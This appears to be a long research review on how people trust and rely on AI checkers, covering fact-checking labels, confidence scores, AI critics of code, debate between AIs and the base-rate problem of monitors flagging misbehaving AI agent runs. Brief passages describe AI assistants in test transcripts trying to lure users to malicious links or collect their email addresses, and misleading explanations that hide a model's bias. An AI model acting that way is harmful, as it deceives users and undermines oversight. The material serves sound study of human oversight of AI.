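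The third experiment also shows why the AI's accuracy matters. With the better AI, people's accuracy rose by 0.23 standard deviations when its verdict was right and fell by 0.41 when it was wrong. Weighting these effects by how often the AI was right or wrong gives a net gain of about 0.10, the overall effect Lu and colleagues report. If the two effects stayed the same, an AI would have to be right more than about 64% of the time to improve people's accuracy overall. In a pilot study, people judging most of these headlines alone were right between 50% and 60% of the time, so the AI had to be somewhat more accurate than they were to help.

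Lu and colleagues also found that the AI influenced people more than the expert did. In the first experiment, seeing a correct AI verdict rather than none multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 2.1, while seeing an expert who was right rather than wrong multiplied them by only 1.3. This comparison favours the expert, because replacing a wrong verdict with a correct one is a bigger change than adding a correct verdict where there was none.

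The design favoured the AI in other ways. Earlier participants had also seen the AI's verdicts, so their judgements partly repeated them, whereas nobody passed on the expert's opinion. The "expert" was only another anonymous participant who claimed to know about health. In the second experiment, participants read that the experts were researchers with verified degrees, and a correct expert multiplied the odds by about 1.8, much closer to the AI's 2.2. These results don't show that people would follow an AI over a professional fact-checker they recognise.

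The effects on sharing were again weaker. The AI that was always right made people favour real headlines over fake ones when deciding what to share. Neither imperfect AI had a significant overall effect on sharing.

### The name and the message

Horne changed only the name on the warning. Many comparisons of AI and human sources also change the message, so any difference they find could come from the source or the message.

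In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 participants, recruited through the survey website Prolific, to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage by political leaning, and a third saw those labels reversed.

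On average, the GroundNews labels raised perceived accuracy most, and ChatGPT raised it almost as much. Conservatives responded less to GroundNews than liberals and moderates did, while ChatGPT had a similar effect across the political spectrum. People also followed ChatGPT's individual verdicts closely, giving the highest ratings to headlines it labelled accurate and the lowest to those it labelled inaccurate.

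Hoq and colleagues see this as evidence that AI is more adaptable and inclusive than institutional labels. But a GroundNews label describes the politics of the coverage, not whether the story is true, so it gave readers little reason to lower their ratings of inaccurate headlines. Attributing the same verdict to both AI and GroundNews would show whether readers were responding to the source or to what the label said. The experiment also measured only how far people moved towards the labels, not whether they judged the headlines better.

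*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* gives a cleaner test of how naming AI as the source affects judgement, in this case as the writer of a text. In its British survey, half of the sample saw a text labelled as AI-generated and the other half saw the same text without a label. People rated the labelled version as less accurate, and because only the label differed, it must have caused the drop. Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether such labels matter, and the paper suggests that this was partly because they relied on volunteers from online panels. Horne, Hoq and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all recruited in this way, so their rankings may not hold for the general public either.

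Readers can apparently doubt what an AI writes and still heed its warnings about what other people write. They may think machines are better suited to checking than to writing, or a warning that a post is false may work no matter who issues it. The small differences between sources in Horne's experiment favour the second explanation.

Differences in content also make it hard to tell whether people trust warnings more when they come from the public. On the social network X, users write short Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites evidence that people trust notes tailored to a post more than generic misinformation flags. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the study behind this finding did not compare the notes with context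 written by professional fact-checkers. People may therefore have trusted the notes for their context, with little regard for who wrote them.

AI systems now also write many of these notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI-written notes, cites an article whose headline attributes 50% of X's notes to eight AI bots. An experiment that compares "AI" with "the community" can still validly test how people respond to the two labels, but on X the labels no longer correspond to two separate groups of writers.

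### What researchers measure as trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for several measurements. Horne's participants rated their trust in the information in a post, which is close to asking whether they believed it, while Seo and colleagues asked about trust in the warning. Others measure trust by reliance. If a reader accepts a fact-checker's warning, her trust in the post falls while her trust in the fact-checker may stay the same.

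Even when the question is clear, a trust rating is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the system is. A rating of four out of five is too high for a system that is wrong half the time, and perhaps too low for one that is nearly always right. A higher rating is therefore an improvement only if people had trusted the system too little.

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how reliable the system is. They can compare people's trust in different systems or in different answers from one system. The second comparison is more relevant to reviewers, who have to decide which answers to accept.

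### Calibrated trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether confidence scores help people decide when to follow an AI. The researchers asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the participants saw a confidence score showing how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

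Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often people chose the AI's prediction, because earlier work had suggested that trust ratings may not predict behaviour. Without confidence scores, people followed the AI about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the scores, they followed it more often when its confidence was above 80%, a strong interaction between seeing the scores and the AI's confidence level (p < .001). The scores had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to let the AI make the prediction without seeing its answer.

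Better calibration did not make people's final decisions significantly more accurate. To see how this can happen, suppose an AI is confident about 100 cases and unsure about another 100. A reviewer disagrees with it on 15 of the confident cases, where the AI is right in 12, and on 40 of the unsure cases, where the AI is right in 21.

Confidence scores now lead her to accept five more of the AI's answers in the first group. On average, this corrects four of her own mistakes and makes her give up one right answer, for a net gain of three correct answers. She also rejects five more of the AI's answers in the second group, where it is right almost exactly half the time, and this loses her a quarter of a correct answer on average. Her reliance on the AI is much better calibrated, but her accuracy over the 200 cases has risen by only 1.4 percentage points.

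The participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. When they rejected an uncertain prediction, their own guess was usually worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibration would help more if people knew things that the AI didn't. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from one version of the AI. But its accuracy on test data fell only from 84% to 83%, so the extra information gave people little advantage.

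In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how each attribute had influenced the AI's prediction. The chart did not lead them to follow the AI more when it was confident, and their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw only the prediction. The comparison groups also had nine people each, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy. But the chart was much less effective than a confidence score at making people follow the AI (p < .001).

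### Trusting the less helpful explanation

Ratings of trust can also favour the wrong design. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that predicted whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. One kind showed four pictures of plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was right on three plates in four.

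In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task researchers often use to test whether people understand a system. In the other, 102 people made their own judgements about the plates. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendations, with one kind of explanation for half of the plates and the other kind for the other half.

The table gives the results for the two kinds of explanation. The d′ and c values are calculated from the average accuracy rates, with a hit defined as rejecting a wrong recommendation.

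| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Own decisions: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Own decisions: sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Own decisions: criterion, c | 0.22 | 0.46 |

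When people made their own decisions, they trusted the AI more with the list of ingredients than with the pictures, and 63% preferred the list. But they caught significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes with the list (p = .01). They seem to have become both more willing to accept its recommendations and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because the AI was right often enough that accepting more of its recommendations lowered accuracy only a little. If half of its recommendations had been wrong, the same rates would have given 70.5% accuracy with the pictures and 64.5% with the list.

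The proxy task would have misled a designer in a different way. People predicting the AI's decisions trusted it more with the picture explanations, and were equally accurate with both kinds. Those results gave no sign that the choice of explanation would matter once the AI made a mistake, or that people's preference would reverse. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance.

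The researchers suspect that mental effort is the cause. People who have to predict an AI's decision must study its explanation, and they prefer the one that is easier to use. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The list took more thought, so they may have skipped it more often while taking its difficulty as a sign of competence. In a smaller study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the pictures, as people had in the proxy task, probably because talking through the explanations made them pay attention to them.

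Higher trust did accompany higher accuracy in another comparison from the same experiment. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 compared with 3.17) and were more accurate (74% compared with 68%). The comparison between the two kinds of explanation also uses group averages, so it doesn't show that the individuals who trusted the AI most were the worst at catching its mistakes.

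More trust can improve results without improving anyone's judgement. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Explanations and figures for the AI's accuracy made people accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their accuracy rose because most of the AI's answers were right.

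Trust can also fall without any clear loss of judgement, as it did when Seo and colleagues added bar charts to warnings about COVID-19 headlines. Designers can raise trust by hiding a model's faults: Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when given misleading explanations as when given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

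### Why low trust is still a problem

In Horne's control group, people's trust in the news had no clear relation to how much they believed the false posts. When the platform warned about those posts, people who trusted the news believed them less than people who distrusted it, because only those who trusted the news took much notice of the warning. Attributing the warning to an AI avoided most of this gap, which is a better argument for doing so than the AI warning's small average advantage.

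Trust may also determine whether people adopt a system. *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors* (Shin and Chan-Olmsted, 2023) surveyed 1,052 Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the output of dEFEND, a program that detects fake news and explains its verdicts. Trust in the program was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use it. But people who already wanted such a tool may have been inclined to trust it, and many people who say they will use a tool never do.

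In a 2021 evaluation by Alharbi, Vu and Thai, cited by Shin and Chan-Olmsted, users did not necessarily place more trust in the more accurate detectors. An accurate detector may therefore need a feature that helps users trust it, such as a confidence score that they can compare with their own experience of the detector.

People can also lose trust in a useful tool quickly. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-based articles using an AI checker and manual tools. Most let the AI start the work and then decided for themselves. Twelve came to trust it when its verdicts agreed with other evidence, or lost trust when they were inconsistent. One stopped using the AI checker for the rest of the session after its first verdict turned out to be wrong.

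Across 79 verdicts, the AI checker agreed with the researchers 71% of the time, and the participants agreed with them 76% of the time. But the checker's performance varied greatly with the type of claim. It was right on 44 of 45 verdicts for one type, and the overall figure implies that it was right on only about 12 of the other 34. Someone who stopped using it altogether would have avoided most of its mistakes but also lost nearly perfect help with the first type.

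## People who check AI output with an AI checker's help

AI companies pay people to check their models' output and use the ratings to train and evaluate those models. As the models improve, their mistakes become harder for raters to spot, so researchers have tried giving raters a second AI that checks the output first. Raters then have to decide how much to rely on a checker that may be more accurate than they are on most items but less accurate on some.

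Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AI-assisted fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The checker was a version of Gemini trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations as evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

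The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. People recruited through Prolific, who could search the web but did not see the checker's work, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several raters improved on this but still left people behind the AI. (The paper gives the accuracy of the majority vote as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.)

The AI's lead came from the sentences it was confident about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of the human raters. Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the whole set, because people decided just 15% of the sentences.

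This kind of routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and on people not finding the same sentences just as hard. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

### What the checker should show

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the checker could help people with cases where its own confidence was low. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, one saw the AI's search results, and one saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

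Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). One caption in the paper gives the starting figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the other numbers.

The table compares this display with one that added the AI's reasoning and verdicts. A hit here means that the reviewer's rating was the opposite of a wrong AI verdict. The d′ and c values and the 45% figure are calculated from the reported percentages.

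| Shown to raters | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The reasoning and verdicts mostly shifted people's decision threshold. Raters who saw them did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong (p < .001), so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

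Results were similar when the confidence score was added to the full display. People were 84% accurate when the AI was right, but showed significant over-reliance when it was wrong. Showing verdicts with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance (p = .042). Verdicts alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong too, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

These raters over-relied on the checker despite repeated warnings. The instructions explained that it was still learning and could make mistakes, the display carried a separate caution, and each verdict had a label stating that it could be incorrect.

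In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. Unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1%, up from about 61%). Showing raters only the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit over working unaided (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

Showing only evidence is promising, but its benefit is not settled. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and nine such tests would produce at least one p-value as low as .023 by chance about one time in five. Evidence alone also did significantly better than only two of the other displays, one with two opposing write-ups and one with verdicts and confidence scores.

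### Did raters resist bad advice, or receive good evidence?

Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance as the drop in accuracy, compared with unaided raters, on sentences where the AI's final verdict was wrong. These sentences were harder for people anyway. The researchers measured under-reliance without comparing against unaided raters. They counted every wrong rating on a sentence the AI had judged correctly, so they found under-reliance in all the groups that had help.

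They also point out a weakness in sorting sentences by the AI's final verdict. The AI may have found sound evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who saw only the evidence could reach the right answer without having resisted any bad advice. The result therefore doesn't show that people would cope as well with misleading quotations. To test that, researchers would have to sort the cases by the quality of the evidence.

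The distinction may not matter much to a designer if the AI usually makes its mistakes in the conclusion, because leaving the conclusion out removes those mistakes while keeping the useful part. It would matter a great deal if the AI searched badly or selected only quotations that supported one side.

### When raters had more practice

To measure the combined effect of routing and evidence, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

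However, the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Many of the raters who saw evidence had therefore probably had more practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the high score.

A third round gives a fairer comparison because it collected aided and unaided ratings from the same experienced pool at the same time. Unaided raters were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, their individual accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round. Combining their majority vote on those sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 90.3% accuracy. When raters also saw search results and quotations, the figure was 90.5%, so the evidence now added almost no benefit. Routing the doubtful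 sentences to people was still more accurate than using the AI alone.

Experienced raters may have learned to find the same evidence themselves, though the study did not test this. They may also have been better from the start, since the study did not randomly assign how much practice raters got, and people who do well at a task may be more likely to return to it.

Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Without the confidence score, the display made no significant difference.

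The same display could become harmful as raters improve, because they lose more accuracy when they follow the AI instead of their own judgement. A rater who always followed the AI on these sentences would be 60.5% accurate, which is about 7 percentage points below unaided raters in the second round and about 14 below those in the third.

The reverse should happen if the checker improves and the raters do not. A display that suits one group of raters and one version of a checker may therefore need retesting when either changes.

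### Harder and more varied tasks

This approach suits fact-checking single sentences, because a quick search often finds the evidence and the AI's confidence was informative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested it on a wider range of problems. Their 1,886 items included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts that people read to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and the 420 people who worked without its help again came from Prolific.

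On the 952 items used for the main test, the AI was right on 68.9% and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 49.9%. Sending people the items they seemed more likely than the AI to get right raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain of about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Routing could give only limited help, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Even a perfect system for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence also didn't identify those items well enough. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, the AI was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and the researchers tried 39 ways of calculating or adjusting its confidence without making it informative.

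People and the AI tended to miss different things in the transcripts. In one set, people noticed an assistant steering the conversation towards getting someone's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest that the type of problem could be a better basis for routing than confidence, but they drew this from the same items and haven't tested it on new ones.

### Showing the AI's two best answers

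Xu and colleagues also gave 46 people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, but only for questions on which the AI had low confidence. Across 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

On the 46 items the AI had answered correctly, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = .006). On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not significant (p = .213). Xu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions led to over-reliance.

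This would not count as over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help. The difference between the two gains may also be due to chance, since their reported margins of error imply that a 12-point gap would arise about one time in twelve if the true gains were equal.

People's choices are better evidence of over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. Adopting a suggestion was not always a mistake, though, because one of the two could be correct even when the main answer was wrong. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

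Another kind of help lets the AI decide which parts of a problem people look at, which can go wrong. In one test, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked people for help with the rest and then combined the answers. This helped on questions that required several separate facts, but it produced the wrong answer on all 17 suspicious-behaviour transcripts.

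In one of these transcripts, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. None were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so answering them all correctly could not have exposed the tutor.

### How much review an AI's confidence can save

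When an AI's confidence helps identify its mistakes, it can reduce the number of cases people need to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *READY or Not* for 16 AI systems that answered audit questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system's stated confidence determined which of its answers went to a clinician.

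Models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate without review, but to reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. These figures also depend on how well reviewers do with the cases they receive, and the experiments at DeepMind suggest that this varies with what reviewers see and how practised they are.

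### AI critics of computer code

A checker can also give the reviewer a list of possible faults, without a verdict on the whole item. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT at OpenAI to do this for code written by ChatGPT. They compared its comments with those of paid contractors, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to.

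Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT produced by itself. They helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's suggestions and less often added their own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though contractors working alone had the fewest.

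A critic that lists more problems will catch more real bugs but also report more false ones, as a human reviewer does when she lowers her threshold for flagging a problem. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by making the critiques longer or shorter. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any of these settings, making fewer spurious comments for the same level of comprehensiveness. Changing the threshold alone can't produce that improvement. However, all of the code in these tests had a known bug, so the results don't show whether the critic would lead people to reject sound code.

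CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it claimed to find a problem, a human reviewer who saw the answer and the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

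The two percentages come from different sets of answers, since the 24% covers only those in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem. The critique may also have persuaded some reviewers that a sound answer was faulty, and no independent check established who was right. The comparison suggests that the first raters missed real problems, but it can't show how many.

### Debates between AIs, with a human judge

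In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's mistakes, so that the person can judge an answer she couldn't have checked alone. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged answers to questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters could quote from the text. When the debaters were human, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single human consultant (p = .04). When AIs took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a consultant, which was not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted less useful evidence than the human debaters and responded poorly to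 each other's arguments. AIs were also less convincing than people when they argued for a wrong answer, so the AI consultant was less likely to mislead judges.

Debate had a clearer advantage in later experiments with AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. When judges chose wrongly in a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

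Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because the adviser has to defend its assigned answer even when that answer is wrong, while in a debate someone always argues for the right one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate improves on a person's own judgement by recording what people believed beforehand. Judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy also made those who started and ended with the wrong answer more confident in it.

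In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the two opposing write-ups were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help. They were no more likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but they also did no better when it was right, so they may have ignored the write-ups. The write-ups were twice as long as any other display, and the AI had no training in arguing for both sides.

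The conflict may also arise because some judges could find out more for themselves than others. In the story experiments, the debaters gave the judge new information by quoting from a text she had not read. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web. The researchers note, from a review of earlier work, that debate has helped when the AI has information the judge lacks and has done little otherwise.

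### The record across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People and AI together tended to beat either alone when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The results from DeepMind fit this pattern. The AI was better than people over the whole set of sentences, and raters who had its help still did worse than the AI alone. People were better on the smaller set that routing picked out, so their judgement could add something there.

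*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers by hand. Across 420 papers, people with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

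Compared with working alone, people gained more from an AI's help when the AI explained its output (p = .002). This doesn't establish that explanations help people recognise an AI's mistakes, because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory. Even if explanations caused the gain, they may only have made people defer more to an AI that was more accurate than they were, as the heatmaps did with the radiologists. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how well the AI does alone, which was measured for only 171 of the 1,955 results in the analysis.

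## False alarms, misses and rare faults

In most of the label experiments, every warning was correct and half of the items were faulty, so anyone who followed the warnings would have been right every time. People who monitor AI agents, screen luggage or read mammograms have a harder task, because their aids make mistakes and very few of the items they check are faulty.

### How many flags are real

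Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 runs and misbehave in 10 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 9 bad runs and about 100 good ones, so only 9 of its 109 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. With hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and base rate b:

share of flags that are real = Hb / [Hb + F(1 − b)]

The next table keeps the same monitor and changes only the base rate.

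| Bad runs in 10,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

A monitor that looks nearly perfect on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs can be wrong about most of the runs it flags in use if bad runs are rare.

The designer can also move the monitor's threshold. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% correspond to a d′ of 3.6. If d′ stays the same and 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, a stricter threshold gives fewer false flags but misses more bad runs:

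| Sound runs flagged | Bad runs caught (of 10) | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8 | 509 | 2% |
| 1% | 9.0 | 109 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 17 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 6 | 82% |

These figures assume that the monitor's scores follow the two bell curves out to their far tails, which may not hold for a real monitor. To catch 90% of the bad runs and be right in half of its flags, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, which corresponds to a d′ of 4.4.

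Designers of safety systems usually set a low threshold for alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, this "fail-safe approach" is meant to minimise missed events and is why false alarms are so common in safety-related work. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) describe the same choice in sonar systems that look for underwater mines (*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*).

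A flag that is probably false can still be worth checking. In the example, a flagged run has an 8% chance of being bad, compared with 0.1% for runs overall. But people may not keep checking when there are eleven false alarms for every real one. Researchers have studied this problem for decades with alarms in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies warnings, distinguished two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance is relaxing when it is silent, though research on AI advice uses the word more broadly. Both terms describe behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that they do not imply that trust is the cause.

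In principle, compliance and reliance should depend on different kinds of error. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make alarms less believable, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a fault in half of them.

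One group had no aid. The others heard a spoken alert from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of the trials. For the aid prone to false alarms, 32 of the 72 alarms were false. For the aid prone to misses, 32 of the 72 silent trials contained a fault. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
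|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the aid caught (of 40) | | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms from the aid (of 40) | | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' sensitivity, d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a true alarm (seconds) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

(For the group without an aid, the response time comes from the corresponding trials.)

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses had no such effect. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

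Misses made students rely less on the aid. Those with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the faults the aid missed, but they reported a fault in 18% of the trials without one. Their joystick control was also worse.

As Dixon and colleagues had expected, false alarms also affected reliance. Before any alarm had sounded, average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss group, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. Students in the false-alarm group evidently watched the gauge while the aid was silent, though they had no need to because it never missed a fault.

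### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, because false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance while misses reduced only reliance. They suggest that false alarms are more noticeable. An operator who checks a false alarm sees the error at once but may learn of a miss late or never, and repeated obvious errors could make her distrust everything the aid does.

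Eye-tracking results support this. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, people flew a simulated drone with an aid that was either perfect or 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. When false alarms were frequent, people looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

The students may, however, have watched the gauge early to prepare for the alarm rather than because they distrusted the silence before it. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student could be almost certain that she would soon have to judge the gauge. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation, because early looks should have made responses faster and these students were the slowest. But the groups had only seven or eight people each, and the difference in tracking error between the two faulty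 aids was not statistically significant.

Larger samples give less support to the idea that one kind of error worsens people's responses to both alarms and silences. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. People complied with alarms without checking more when a larger share of alarms was real (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and relied on silences without checking more when a larger share of silences was right (0.89). How often they checked the aid against other information seemed to depend more on errors in its silences (−0.90) than on errors in its alarms (−0.52), though the difference was marginal (p = .08). In Schuler's own experiment, with 125 participants, people adjusted separately to the two kinds of error as they got feedback on each trial.

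Findings from driving research are also mixed. The experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* suggest that frequent false alarms reduce compliance, but participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

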